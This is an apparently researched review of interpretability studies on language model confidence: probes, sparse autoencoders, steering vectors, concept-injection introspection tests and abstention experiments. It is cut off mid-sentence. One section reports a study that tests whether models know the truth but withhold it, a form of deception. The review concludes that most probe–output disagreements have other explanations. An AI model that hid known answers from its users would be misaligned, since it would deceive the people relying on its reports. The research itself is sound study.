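Comparing different answers to the same question rules out question difficulty as an explanation. Gekhman and colleagues did this with instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B, using about 1,700 questions with a single right answer, such as who wrote a certain book. They sampled 1,000 answers to each question and added the right answer if the model had not produced it. They then measured how often a score ranked a right answer above a wrong one.

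One question was which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus that shares part of its name with a BMW engine. These were the scores for Gemma:

| Candidate | Right? | Probability of writing it | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
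| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | No | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| Pairs ranked correctly | | 3 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

Gemma usually wrote "BMW", but the probe ranked both right answers above all four wrong ones. Across all the questions, the probe ranked an average of 40% more pairs correctly than the best score based on output probabilities. The advantage was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama.

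For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong candidate even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts. A low output probability is therefore poor evidence that a model lacks an answer. Using the probe to choose among the sampled answers raised accuracy only from 21.2% to 23.7%.

Gekhman and colleagues had to put "Volvo Buses" in the model's input to score it. Their result shows that the activations distinguish the right answer once the model has read it, but not that the model represented "Volvo Buses" while writing "BMW". Similarly, a high score for 15 after the sequence 7, 11, 15 would show that a model can recognise 15 as right, but not that it computed 15 when it answered 19.

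*Are language models aware of the road not taken?* (Zur, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) decoded alternative answers while the model was still working towards its answer, but the questions were multiple-choice, so the model had already read every candidate. To find out which answers the model could still reach, the researchers used a method from *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (2024). At each token of a written solution, they substituted other probable tokens, let the model finish the solution many times and counted the final answers. *Forking Paths* found that a single token could move GPT-3.5 from low to high confidence in an answer.

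In one of Zur and colleagues' examples, Llama 3.2 3B Instruct had to work out the profit or loss on a book sold for 25.75, given that a price of 27.50 would bring a 10% profit. The right answer is a 3% profit. Until the model wrote the word "loss", it could still reach that answer, but afterwards it nearly always finished with a 3% loss.

The researchers trained a linear probe to predict this distribution of final answers from the activations at each token. They scored it by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true distribution o and the probe's prediction q:

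$$D = \sum_a o(a) \log \frac{o(a)}{q(a)}$$

A perfect prediction scores 0. If the true probabilities are 0.7 and 0.3, predicting 0.5 for each scores 0.08, and predicting 0.9 and 0.1 scores 0.15.

At layer 8, the probe's average score was 0.11 (lower is better), compared with 0.85 for always predicting the most common answer. To test how much the text alone revealed, the researchers trained a second probe on the activations of Google's Gemma 2 2B as it read the same text. This probe scored 0.19, so most of the information was in the written reasoning, and a smaller part seemed to be specific to Llama.

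This is direct evidence that a model's activations can carry information about other answers it might still give, at least when the question lists them. It doesn't show whether a model computes alternatives that nobody has listed. Zur and colleagues also used only ten questions and tested the probe on other tokens from the same solutions. Neighbouring tokens tend to have similar distributions, so the probe may not work on new questions. Gemma is also the smaller model and may simply understand the text less well.

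In both studies, the alternatives were rival answers to questions with one right answer. Yan and Jia studied how Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B list answers to questions with several right answers. They converted each layer's output directly into logits, rather than training a probe, to see which tokens the layer makes more or less probable.

The logits of all three requested answers rose from the middle layers on, even before the model had written the first one, and the model began suppressing earlier answers at about layer 28 of 32. Yan and Jia analysed only lists in which all three answers were right, so the result applies to facts the model knows well. For Llama, those lists covered 122 of 168 countries but only 261 of 2,077 musical artists.

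Applying the same method to "Name a city in Canada" would show whether the other cities are also active when the prompt doesn't ask for a list.

### What OpenAI has published from inside GPT-4

OpenAI has examined GPT-4's activations with sparse autoencoders, which look for recurring patterns without labeled data. In *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) trained one with 16 million possible features on activations from 40 billion tokens of text. The activations came from a layer five-sixths of the way through the network.

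For each token, the autoencoder takes the activations x, computes a score for every feature, keeps the k highest scores and sets the rest to zero. It then tries to rebuild the activations from the few features that remain:

$$z = \text{TopK}\bigl(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b)\bigr), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\, z + b$$

Training adjusts the two matrices and the constant b to minimise the squared difference between x and the reconstruction. Because only a few features can be active at once, many come to stand for something recognisable. Researchers find out what a feature stands for by reading text that activates it.

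OpenAI's *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4* (Gao et al., 2024) gives the example of a feature for phrases about things, especially people, being flawed. It also mentions features for technical concepts, such as algebraic rings, and features that respond to the same concept in several languages. None of these features tracks GPT-4's confidence in its answers.

This is very weak evidence that GPT-4 has no such feature, because the examples are only a handful of the 16 million features. A confidence feature would also be hard to recognise from the text that activates it, since the passages on which GPT-4 was confident might have nothing else in common. OpenAI says many of the features activate with no clear pattern.

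The autoencoder may also have missed a representation of confidence. When Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activations with the autoencoder's reconstructions, GPT-4 predicted text only about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computing power, so the features leave out a good deal of information. The autoencoder also processed only 64 tokens of text at a time, which they say may be too few to show GPT-4's most interesting behaviour.

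In "Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders", OpenAI searched for the single feature that best predicted the label in each of 61 yes-or-no classification tasks. The same search could find a confidence feature if the labels recorded whether GPT-4 had answered a question correctly. Outside researchers can't run it because OpenAI released a viewer for the GPT-4 features but not the model's activations.

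### Why a probe and a model's output can disagree

*Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) tested whether a model knows the truth and withholds it when a probe favours one answer and the model writes another. It used GPT2-XL, an early OpenAI model with public weights, and the open-weight GPT-J. In the paper's example, the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.70 when asked whether the singer Sting is a police officer, while a linear probe on its activations favours "no". The table gives the percentage of questions each method got right.

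| | BoolQ | SciQ | CREAK |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL, output probabilities | 61.8 | 76.1 | 51.1 |
| GPT2-XL, probe | 62.9 | 78.8 | 63.5 |
| GPT-J, output probabilities | 61.8 | 84.1 | 50.4 |
| GPT-J, probe | 62.5 | 88.6 | 71.0 |

The probes did better than the model's outputs in every comparison, but most of the disagreements had explanations other than deception. Often the output was confidently wrong while the probe was uncertain, so the probe was better calibrated but did not identify the right answer. In other cases, the probe and the output were each better on different questions. Averaging the two raised GPT-J's accuracy on SciQ to 90.5%, so the output must have carried some information that the probe lacked.

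If a model were withholding information encoded in its activations, the probe should assign high probability to the correct answer when the output assigns high probability to a wrong one. Such cases were rare on BoolQ and SciQ and common only on CREAK, where the output probabilities were no better than guessing. Liu and colleagues used a single prompt format for each dataset and think a better prompt would probably change the CREAK results.

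Some of the probes' lead may also come from their training on labelled answers. When the researchers fine-tuned GPT2-XL on correct answers, its outputs beat the probe by 6.9 percentage points on SciQ and 4.0 on CREAK, though the probe was still 1.7 points ahead on BoolQ.

If a model replied only "19" when asked to continue a number sequence, and a probe then gave 15 a high score, the model might have computed 15 as an answer and left it out. It is also possible that the probe learned from its training examples how to judge continuations of number sequences, using features that play no part in the model's reply.

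Liu and colleagues add that a model may use a feature even if a probe fails to find it. The information may be in a form that a linear probe can't read. Even when a probe succeeds, an intervention on the activations is needed to determine whether the model uses the feature.

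## Interventions on the activations that carry confidence

In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran and colleagues could decode Gemma 3 27B's stated confidence from the activations at two neighbouring tokens, but only changing the activations at one of them altered that confidence.

Probes alone would not have shown this difference. An intervention reveals it by changing the activations while keeping the text the same. The evidence comes from open-weight models and from Claude models, which Anthropic's researchers can edit.

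### Steering and patching

To build a steering vector, researchers contrast two sets of runs. Kumaran and colleagues took 25 questions on which Gemma rated its answer "almost certain" and 25 on which it chose "no chance". They averaged the activations at one token and layer in each set, subtracted one average from the other, and added the result to the activations during new runs:

$$v = \mu_{\text{high}} - \mu_{\text{low}}, \qquad \tilde{r} = r + \alpha v$$

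Here r is the original activations and α is the strength of the intervention. If three activations average (2.0, −1.0, 0.5) in the confident runs and (1.0, 0.0, 0.5) in the others, v is the difference, (1.0, −1.0, 0.0). With α = 0.5, adding αv changes activations of (1.2, 0.4, 0.9) to (1.7, −0.1, 0.9). Subtracting αv instead should lower the model's confidence.

A push of this size might change the model's behaviour just by disrupting the network. To check, researchers add a random vector of the same length. If the random vector has no effect, the size of the push can't explain the change. This control is easier to pass than it looks, because in a space of 4,096 dimensions a random vector has a typical cosine of about 0.016 with any given direction (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated). Adding it therefore barely changes the activations along any direction the model uses. A harder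 test is to add a meaningful vector where it should have no effect, as Kumaran and colleagues did by steering at other tokens.

Activation patching copies activations from one run into another. Teplica and colleagues used a form of it, hiding the name in a question and then restoring the original activations one place at a time. The usual score, recovery, is the share of the lost effect that the restored activations bring back.

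### When Gemma computes its confidence

Gemma answered 77.4% of a set of trivia questions correctly. Kumaran and colleagues then showed it each question with the answer it had given, followed by a line break and a request to rate the answer on a ten-level scale. The prompt ended with a colon, after which Gemma wrote its rating. The ratings had an AUROC of 0.71.

Gemma might compute the rating at the colon, from the question and the answer. Or it might evaluate the answer as soon as it ends, store the evaluation at the line break and retrieve it at the colon. Information in Gemma flows only from earlier tokens to later ones, so the activations at the line break cannot depend on the request for a rating, which comes later. Steering there should therefore change the rating only if Gemma has already evaluated the answer.

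Steering at the line break could raise or lower the rating, most strongly at layers 21 to 25 of 62. Steering at the colon worked best at layers 30 to 35, which is consistent with the evaluation moving from the line break to the colon. Steering at the token after the line break had no effect.

In the patching experiment, the researchers replaced the input for each answer with an average over other answers, and Gemma's confidence rating fell to the lowest level. Restoring the layer 25 activations at the line break recovered 24.3% of the lost confidence, while restoring them at the next token recovered none. Since the recovery was only partial, other places probably carry the information too.

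The activations at the line break might carry the content of the answer rather than an evaluation of it. To test this, Kumaran and colleagues moved these activations from one question to another. Activations from a low-confidence question lowered the rating of a high-confidence one, and the reverse swap raised the rating of a low-confidence one. Swaps between questions with similar ratings had much less effect, even though they also brought in the content of a different answer.

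The researchers also blocked attention between chosen tokens, so that one could not read from another. These are the results for a short version of the prompt:

| Blocked connection | Share of ratings that changed |
|---|---|
| Colon to question and answer | about 10%, the same as for a control token |
| Colon to line break | about 21% |
| Line break to answer | about 20% |

With the full prompt, blocking the colon from attending to the line break had no measurable effect, possibly because the more than one hundred tokens between them passed the information on. Together, the experiments are still good evidence that Gemma evaluates an answer before it reads a request for a rating. Qwen 2.5 7B and the reasoning model Magistral Small 24B gave broadly similar results, except that overwriting the activations at the line break had no effect in Magistral, perhaps because the written reasoning carried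 the same information.

It is less certain that Gemma makes this evaluation in ordinary conversation. The prompt began with a statement that Gemma would see a question and its own earlier answer, which may have been a cue that a judgement would follow.

Token probabilities explain little of the stored evaluation. Six summaries of the answer's token probabilities, including the mean and the minimum, together accounted for 10.0% of the variation in Gemma's ratings, and activations at the line break accounted for a further 38%. The summaries describe only the answer Gemma wrote, so the activations might also reflect how probable the other answers were. However, steering at the last token before the answer, where the network computes the distribution for the answer's first token, did not change the rating. This favours a second-order system, in which a separate computation evaluates the answer.

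The timing matters because the end of an answer is where GPT-4 would either stop or add "or 15". If GPT-4 works like Gemma, it has already stored an evaluation of the answer 19 by then. But Kumaran and colleagues measured only the rating, so they did not test whether the stored evaluation affects what else a model writes.

### Unnatural activations and mixed vectors

Steering can push a network into states that no text would produce, and the network's behaviour in those states may reveal little about how it normally works. Kumaran and colleagues compared the steered activations with the natural variation between questions. At a steering strength of 2, the cosine between the original and steered activations was 0.999, inside the natural range of 0.998 to 1.000. At a strength of 5, it was 0.992 to 0.994, below that range, although the researchers describe all their interventions as within it.

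The control token is a better answer to the objection, because steering moved the activations there by about as much and did not change the rating. The swaps also help, because the swapped activations all came from real runs, even if they were unnatural in their new place.

A harder objection is that a "confidence vector" may also represent things other than confidence. Kumaran and colleagues ruled out some of these. They built the vector only from questions that Gemma had answered correctly, so it could not separate right answers from wrong ones. They also had GPT-4o mini check the answers for hedges such as "maybe", and it found none. But questions that Gemma rates "almost certain" are probably also easier and about better-known subjects. Neither check rules out that the vector represents familiarity with the subject, which could also raise the rating.

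Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, found that a model's activations just after it answers are only loosely related to whether the answer is correct. Gemma 4 31B, a newer Google model, answered a question and was later prompted to either show its answer to a user or reply "I don't know". Probes on the activations just after the answer, before the prompt that offered this choice, predicted the choice with an AUROC of 0.94 but the answer's correctness with an AUROC of only 0.66.

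The stored state therefore seems closer to a tendency to stick with the answer than to an estimate of how likely the answer is to be right. It could still determine whether a model mentions alternatives. In that case, a single answer would indicate that the model tends to stick with it, which is weaker evidence that the answer is right than a high estimate would be.

To separate verbal confidence from token probability, Kumaran built a steering vector for each and removed their overlap. If v is the vector for verbal confidence and u the vector for token probability, scaled to length 1, the part of v that is unrelated to u is

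$$v_{\perp} = v - (v \cdot u)\,u$$

For v = (3, 4) and u = (1, 0), this leaves (0, 4). Pushing Gemma 4 towards low confidence along the remaining vector made it abstain more often, so the effect did not depend on the overlap with token probability. Kumaran could not run this test on Gemma 3 27B because its two vectors were too similar (cosine about 0.80). In earlier work on abstention, Kumaran and colleagues estimated that changes in confidence accounted for 67% of the effect of steering in Gemma 3 27B, and changes in the abstention policy for 26%.

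### Right answers that lose at the output

Interventions can also test why a model leaves out an answer that a probe finds in its activations. In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Ruscio and Thompson (2026) gave 500 factual questions to each of eight Llama, Qwen and Mistral models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They focused on failures, where the first token of the right answer did not get the highest score among tokens containing a letter or digit.

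In 27 to 31% of the failures, a trained probe on the middle layers ranked the right token above other answers of the same type, such as other cities. A control probe with the same design but random labels did so in 10 to 15%. So the right answer was sometimes decodable even though the model wrote something else.

The model's choice depends on the final activations h. Each token a has its own list of weights W<sub>a</sub>, and its logit is the product of the two. Ruscio and Thompson call the part of h that points along W<sub>a</sub> the support for the token. They changed only that part, setting it to T, the median support for right answers when the model succeeded:

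$$s_a = h \cdot \frac{W_a}{\lVert W_a \rVert}, \qquad h' = h + (T - s_a)\,\frac{W_a}{\lVert W_a \rVert}$$

Suppose W<sub>a</sub> has length 2 and the support is 3, so the right token has a logit of 6 and ranks below a competitor with a logit of 8. Raising the support to 5 gives the right token a logit of 10, but it also changes the competitor's logit if the two tokens' weights overlap. The right token then ranks above the competitor if the competitor's logit rises to 9, but not if it rises to 11.

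The table gives the share of failures in which each edit made the model choose the right first token. The last column gives the share in which the full answer was then correct.

| Model | Right answer's support raised (%) | Competitor's support changed (%) | Random push of equal size (%) | Full answer correct after raising support (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 83.0 | 4.3 | 0.5 | 30.5 |
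| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | 92.2 | 3.5 | 0.0 | 35.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84.9 | 7.3 | 0.6 | 38.0 |
| Qwen2.5 3B Instruct | 90.6 | 2.6 | 0.0 | 31.2 |
| Mistral 7B | 87.0 | 7.6 | 0.0 | 33.9 |

Across all eight models, increasing support for the right answer recovered the first token in 83.0 to 92.2% of failures, compared with 0.0 to 0.6% for the random push. Changing only the competitor recovered it in 2.6 to 7.6%. Most failures therefore resulted from too little support for the right answer, at least in the sense that adding support was enough to fix them.

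These high rates are not evidence that the models represented the right answers internally. The researchers used the right answer to choose the direction of the push, and a strong enough push towards any token will usually make the model write it. The edit even worked slightly less well on failures where the right answer was decodable. Most of the full answers were still wrong, because one token rarely determines the rest.

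Models sometimes answer a question correctly in one format and incorrectly in another, which gives better evidence that the answer was present. Ruscio and Thompson found 18 to 45 such pairs for each model. When they copied the activations entering the last quarter of the network from the successful run into the failing one, the model produced the right first token in 55.6 to 88.9% of cases. Activations from a successful run on a different question did this in at most 12.0% of cases. The weights must already have contained the fact, and the wording of the prompt affected whether it reached the output with enough support.

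A model can therefore represent an answer but leave it out just because another token has a higher logit, as the most-probable-answer account suggests for 15. No rule or confidence estimate needs to hold the answer back. The experiment doesn't test why a model stops after one answer, because the questions called for only one and the edits applied only to that answer's first token.

In the first version of their paper, Ruscio and Thompson reached the opposite conclusion for Qwen2.5 3B because their code normalised the final activations twice. This error made raising the right answer's support seem to have almost no effect. In the corrected version, which also uses different prompts, the edit recovers 90.7% of the model's failures.

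### Default behaviour and the signals that override it

A fixed rule and a confidence-like signal can work together. In 2025, Anthropic researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku declines to answer questions about people it doesn't recognise. They used features, which are recurring patterns in the activations, like those in OpenAI's study of GPT-4.

When asked which sport Michael Batkin (an invented or obscure name) plays, Claude apologised and said it could not find a record of him. A group of "can't answer" features promoted this reply. These features seem to be active by default whenever a user asks a question, and features for unfamiliar names strengthen them. When the question was about Michael Jordan, features for known people and known answers suppressed the "can't answer" features, and Claude replied "Basketball".

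The researchers tested this explanation by changing the features. When Claude was asked about Michael Batkin, switching on the "known answer" features made it name a seemingly random sport, such as chess. When it was asked about Michael Jordan, suppressing them sometimes made its reply sound unsure.

The signal that overrides Claude's default of declining to answer is closer to familiarity with a name than to confidence in an answer. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Claude named one that he did not write. His name had weakly activated the "known" features, and suppressing those features strongly enough made Claude decline to answer.

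The account is incomplete. Switching on the "unfamiliar name" features did not make Claude decline the question about Michael Jordan, and many of the edits that worked had to be much stronger than the features' natural activity.

GPT-4 might similarly give one answer by default, unless some signal of doubt or ambiguity is strong enough to prevent this. Whenever the signal was too weak, GPT-4 would appear to follow a fixed rule of giving one answer.

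*Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi, 2026) found the opposite default in Qwen3-4B, which sounds certain unless a small set of features prevents it. The study used short stories in which, for example, a pencil is in a red, white or blue box. If the story rules out red and white, the pencil is in the blue box, but if it rules out only white, the pencil might be in the blue box.

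In the uncertain stories, the model wrongly expressed certainty in 14% of cases when it could express uncertainty with words such as "might", 27% when it could reply "I don't know", and 80% when it could give a score below 5 on a scale from 1 to 5.

The researchers then selected 20 features that were more active in uncertain stories and that pushed the model towards "might" or "could". Multiplying their activity by 2.5 corrected 32 of 34 overconfident statements. Suppressing these features in stories where the model had correctly expressed uncertainty reduced its success rate from 99% to 0%. Suppressing the 20 main features for certainty had no effect, and neither did changing random features.

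Boosting the features produced "might" and "could", as expected, since the researchers chose the features for their effect on those words. The results for abstention are more informative, because "I don't know" shares no words with the hedges. Tripling the features' activity changed 30 of 82 overconfident answers to "I don't know". It changed only 1 of 241 overconfident scores, because the model assigned the score 5 an average probability of 0.95 in those cases. The same change inside the model can therefore alter its words but leave its numerical score at the maximum.

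The pencil stories resemble ambiguous number sequences in that the text itself leaves more than one possibility open, so the uncertainty doesn't come from gaps in the model's knowledge. Features that respond to open possibilities might be more relevant to whether a model mentions alternatives than features that track its chance of being right. But the evidence comes from one small model, and the phrase "might be in the blue box" expresses uncertainty without mentioning the red box as an alternative.

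### Reports of injected concepts

Researchers can also use steering to check a model's reports about its own state, because they know what they added to its activations. In 2025, Anthropic tested its Claude models this way in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. The researchers made a vector for a word such as "bread" by recording the model's activations when they asked it about bread and subtracting the average activations for other words. They then told the model that they might inject a "thought" into its activations, added the vector, and asked whether it noticed one.

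At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 reported the injection and named the concept in about 20% of trials. The production models reported no injected thoughts in 100 trials without an injection. Random vectors had to be much larger to have any effect, and even then the model reported only 9 of 100. The concept vectors did not make it answer "yes" more often to unrelated questions, so a general tendency to agree does not explain the result. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* also describes a kind of "brain damage" at high strengths, in which the concept takes over the reply.

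Another Anthropic experiment more closely resembles a model evaluating its own answer. Researchers inserted an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into Claude's previous reply and asked whether it had meant to say it. Claude usually said the word was an accident. When they also injected the vector for "bread" into the activations before that reply, Claude more often accepted the word as its own. Injecting the vector after the reply had no similar effect. Claude therefore seems to compare what it wrote with earlier activations that reflect what it was about to write, which is some evidence that a model can use information from before an answer to judge it afterwards.

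Noticing that something is unusual is easier than identifying it. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, injected 821 concepts into two large open-weight models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. At the best layer for each measure, Qwen reported an injection in 53.9% of coherent replies but named the right concept in only 13.9%. Three-quarters of its wrong guesses were "apple". Some of its reports came from a tendency to say "yes" to this kind of prompt. Under one of the stronger injections, it also claimed 29% of the time to feel as though it had hands. At the layers with the clearest effect, reports of injected thoughts were still more common than such false claims.

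By analogy, a model may detect that something is wrong with an answer without having access to the alternative. It could then hedge on the answer 19 but be unable to name 15 as the alternative.

Models can also detect more than their default replies show. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) found features in Gemma 3 27B that promote the answer "no" unless other features, which respond to the injection, suppress them. This resembles how Claude's "can't answer" features work. Removing a direction in the activations that makes Gemma refuse requests raised detection from 10.8% to 63.8% and false reports from zero to 7.3%. In another open model, OLMo 3.1 32B, reliable detection first appeared after training on pairs of preferred and rejected replies.

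The same study found that the injected vectors carried more than the concepts they were meant to represent. The vectors that Gemma detected differed from those it missed along a direction with "facts" and "knowledge" at one end and "confused" and "ambiguous" at the other. Changing the detected vectors' values along this direction to ones typical of the missed vectors lowered detection from 66.1% to 39.0%. A vector for an ordinary noun can therefore carry something like confidence, and a vector meant to represent confidence can also carry other information.

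*Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026) found that a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters usually denied that an injection had occurred, even though its middle layers showed clear signs of detecting it. Adding to the prompt a document arguing that AI introspection is possible raised detection in the model's replies from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false reports rose by only 0.6 percentage points. The weights were the same in both cases, so the earlier denials did not mean that the model lacked the information. Similarly, GPT-4's failure to mention 15 is weak evidence that it did not represent 15 internally.

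## Whether models answer or abstain according to their confidence

If a model uses its confidence and is allowed to abstain, it should abstain more often on questions it is likely to get wrong. Researchers can easily test abstention by adding it as an option to a multiple-choice question and counting how often the model picks it. Neuroscientists test confidence in rodents and primates in much the same way, by letting the animal opt out of a trial.

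In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran and colleagues ran a four-phase test of this kind on GPT-4o and three open-weight models (Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B), but not on GPT-4.

The researchers describe abstention as a process with two stages. The model first forms a confidence C in its best answer, then compares C with a threshold T and tends to abstain if C is lower:

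$$P(\text{abstain}) = \sigma\!\left(\frac{T - C}{\tau}\right)$$

Here σ is the logistic function, and τ, the policy temperature, sets how gradually the model shifts from abstaining to answering as its confidence rises. With T = 0.7 and τ = 0.2, a model abstains on 82% of questions at a confidence of 0.4, on half of them at 0.7 and on 27% at 0.9. With τ close to zero, it always abstains below 0.7 and never above. An experiment can therefore change either the confidence or the threshold, and Kumaran and colleagues tried both.

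### GPT-4o with and without the option to abstain

In Phase 1, GPT-4o answered 1,000 factual questions, each with four options, by writing a single digit. One question was who received an engineering award in 2010. The options were the winner, another scientist with a Japanese name, Linus Pauling and "Golden Gate". GPT-4o was right 63.7% of the time.

The researchers took the probability of the digit the model chose and corrected it by temperature scaling on 1,000 other questions. They call the result calibrated confidence, although it is a property of the output distribution. It is unclear how well this measure separated right answers from wrong ones, because the main text gives an AUROC of 0.90 but a supplementary table for the 1,000 test questions gives 0.746. The lower figure is more plausible, since Kumaran later found values between 0.62 and 0.80 for four models, including GPT-4o.

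Phase 2 repeated the questions with a fifth option, to abstain. The prompt warned that some questions might have no correct answer, although every question had one, and advised choosing the fifth option to avoid an error. GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of the questions, answered 30.0% correctly and got 13.4% wrong.

GPT-4o was only slightly selective about which questions it answered. Its accuracy on those questions was 69.1%, 5.4 percentage points higher than in Phase 1. It had answered 637 questions correctly in Phase 1, compared with 300 this time. Its preferred answer stayed the same on 82% of the questions. If it had stayed the same on all of them, GPT-4o would have correctly answered about 337 of the 566 questions it declined, or 60%.

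### Predicting when GPT-4o abstains

To find out what GPT-4o's abstentions depended on, Kumaran and colleagues fitted a logistic model to them:

$$P(\text{abstain}) = \sigma(\beta_0 + \beta_C\,\text{confidence} + \beta_D\,\text{difficulty})$$

Confidence is the calibrated figure from Phase 1, before GPT-4o could abstain. A regression with confidence as the only predictor of abstention had an intercept (β<sub>0</sub>) of 2.746 and a confidence coefficient (β<sub>C</sub>) of −4.871. The regression predicts that GPT-4o abstains on 69% of questions at a confidence of 0.4 and on 24% at 0.8.

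The researchers compared confidence with three other predictors:

| Predictor | How the researchers measured it | Pseudo-R² on its own |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence | Calibrated probability of the Phase 1 answer | 0.106 |
| Difficulty | Share of right answers in 20 runs of GPT-4o with the options shuffled | 0.019 |
| Topic and wording | Ten numbers summarising an embedding of the question, a list of numbers that reflects its meaning | 0.017 |
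| Retrievability | Similarity between the question and text found on Wikipedia | 0.005 |

In a model that included all the predictors on the same scale, confidence had about ten times the effect of any other predictor. This is good evidence that GPT-4o was not just declining certain topics or generally hard questions. But the other measures were rough. The ten numbers used to summarize the embeddings kept only 23% of their variation, and the Wikipedia search failed for 32% of the questions, which all got a retrievability score of zero.

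Confidence also left most of the behaviour unexplained. The pseudo-R² compares the log-likelihood of the observed choices under two models, one that uses the predictor and one that gives every question the same 56.6% chance of abstention:

$$1 - \frac{-611.7}{-684.4} = 0.106$$

A perfect predictor would have a pseudo-R² of 1. Pseudo-R² values tend to be lower than ordinary R² values, but 0.106 is still modest, and adding all the other predictors raised it only to 0.139.

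The paper estimates that GPT-4o's implicit threshold T, the confidence at which it was equally likely to answer or abstain, was 77%. This is hard to reconcile with the coefficients for confidence alone, which give a threshold of 2.746 / 4.871, or 56%. The 77% estimate comes from a statistical model that also includes difficulty, but difficulty had too little effect to explain the gap.

The link between confidence and abstention also has a simpler explanation, which doesn't require the model to assess anything. Suppose the digit 5, the option for abstaining, always gets a logit of 4. If the four answers to one question have logits of 6, 2, 1 and 0, the model chooses the first answer. If the answers to another have logits of 3, 2.5, 2 and 2, it abstains. Without the fifth option, the top answers would have had probabilities of 0.97 and 0.43. This model abstains when its confidence is low, but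 only because no answer has a logit above 4. It outputs 5 because that is the most probable token, just as it outputs 19 in the number sequence.

### Steering Gemma towards and away from abstention

Phase 3 required access to activations, so the researchers used Gemma 3 27B. They built a steering vector from Phase 2 runs in which Gemma had answered correctly. For each run they calculated the margin between the probability of the best answer and the probability of abstaining:

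$$m = \max_{i \in \{1,\dots,4\}} C_i - C_{\text{abstain}}$$

The vector was the difference in average activations between 25 high-margin runs and 25 low-margin runs. The researchers balanced the two groups so that each of the digits 1 to 4 was chosen about equally often. They then added or subtracted the vector at the last token of the prompt while Gemma answered 500 other questions.

Without steering, Gemma abstained on about 28% of the questions. The strongest steering towards low confidence raised this to 66.5%, and the strongest steering towards high confidence lowered it to 7.0%. Gemma answered only a third of the questions when steered towards low confidence, but its accuracy on them was not much higher, at 59.2% compared with 53.7% when steered towards high confidence.

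A mediation analysis then estimated how much of the effect came from each of the two stages. The first route is a change in confidence, which the researchers measured as the change in the margin m. The second is a change in policy, meaning that Gemma abstains more or less often at the same confidence. The strength of a route is the effect of steering on the intermediate quantity multiplied by that quantity's effect on abstention:

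| Route | Effect on the log-odds of abstaining | Share of the total effect |
|---|---|---|
| Through confidence | −0.55 | 67.1% |
| Through policy | −0.22 | 26.2% |
| Total effect of steering | −0.82 | |

Controlling for question difficulty raised the confidence share to 71.0%. These shares are approximate. The analysis also found a direct effect of −0.32 that went through neither route, so the parts add up to more than the total. The researchers attribute the excess to the nonlinear logistic function.

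### Did steering change confidence or the abstain option?

In the high-margin runs, the best answer had an average probability of 0.64 and abstention had 0.12. In the low-margin runs, the averages were 0.29 and 0.27. Because both probabilities differed, the vector may represent confidence in the answer, or it may only make the digit 5 more or less probable, which would also change the abstention rate.

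Kumaran and colleagues say they built the vector this way because a steering vector should come from the context in which it is applied, and only Phase 2 contains the confidence that Gemma uses when it can abstain. This is a sensible way to find a vector that works, but it doesn't show that the vector represents confidence.

They also point out that steering tended to raise the probability of the best answer when it lowered the probability of abstaining (correlation −0.89). However, the five probabilities add up to 1, so lowering one must raise the total of the others.

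The mediation analysis is also inconclusive. Under greedy decoding, Gemma abstains exactly when the digit 5 is more probable than every answer, that is, when the margin is negative. Any vector that changes Gemma's choice has to change the margin, so the finding that most of the effect goes through the margin is little evidence about whether Gemma assesses its answer.

A later experiment by Kumaran, which steered Gemma 4 31B with vectors for verbal confidence and token probability, largely avoids this problem. The vectors came from activations recorded just after Gemma had answered, before the prompt mentioned abstention, so they could not have been built from the probability of an abstain option. Each vector still changed how often Gemma abstained after the part it shared with the other vector was removed. Steering towards high verbal confidence had a smaller effect than steering towards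 low verbal confidence, perhaps because Gemma rarely abstained to begin with. This is better causal evidence than the original steering result, though it comes from one model and 200 test questions.

### What Gemma's activations contained before it answered

Kumaran and colleagues also trained linear probes on Gemma 3 27B's activations at the last token before its answer in Phase 1. The probes explained 58% of the variation in calibrated confidence and 39% of the variation in verbal confidence. Adding one measure to the activations barely improved predictions of the other. Activations at the last token of the question, before Gemma had read the options, predicted neither measure. The researchers conclude that each measure captures only part of a richer internal state that forms as the model processes the options.

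These activations were only weakly related to whether the answer was right, with an AUROC of 0.59. Any information they contained about correctness beyond the two confidence measures did not help predict abstention.

Gemma's activations also contained other information that predicted abstention. A probe still predicted the model's later abstentions with an AUROC of 0.75 after the researchers accounted for verbal confidence and the full set of answer probabilities. They leave open what this information is. It might be a finer assessment of the answer, or the overall level of the four logits, which doesn't affect the answers' probabilities relative to one another but matters once a fifth option is available.

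### Instructed thresholds

In Phase 4, the second-stage prompt instead told the model to rate its chance of being right from 0 to 100 without writing the number down, then to answer only if the rating was above a stated threshold. The researchers repeated all the questions at 11 thresholds, from 0% to 100%.

GPT-4o abstained more often as the threshold rose, and its confidence from Phase 1 had about as much effect as the threshold did. Adding confidence to a model that used only the threshold raised the pseudo-R² from 0.105 to 0.241. The fitted threshold at which GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or abstain was roughly

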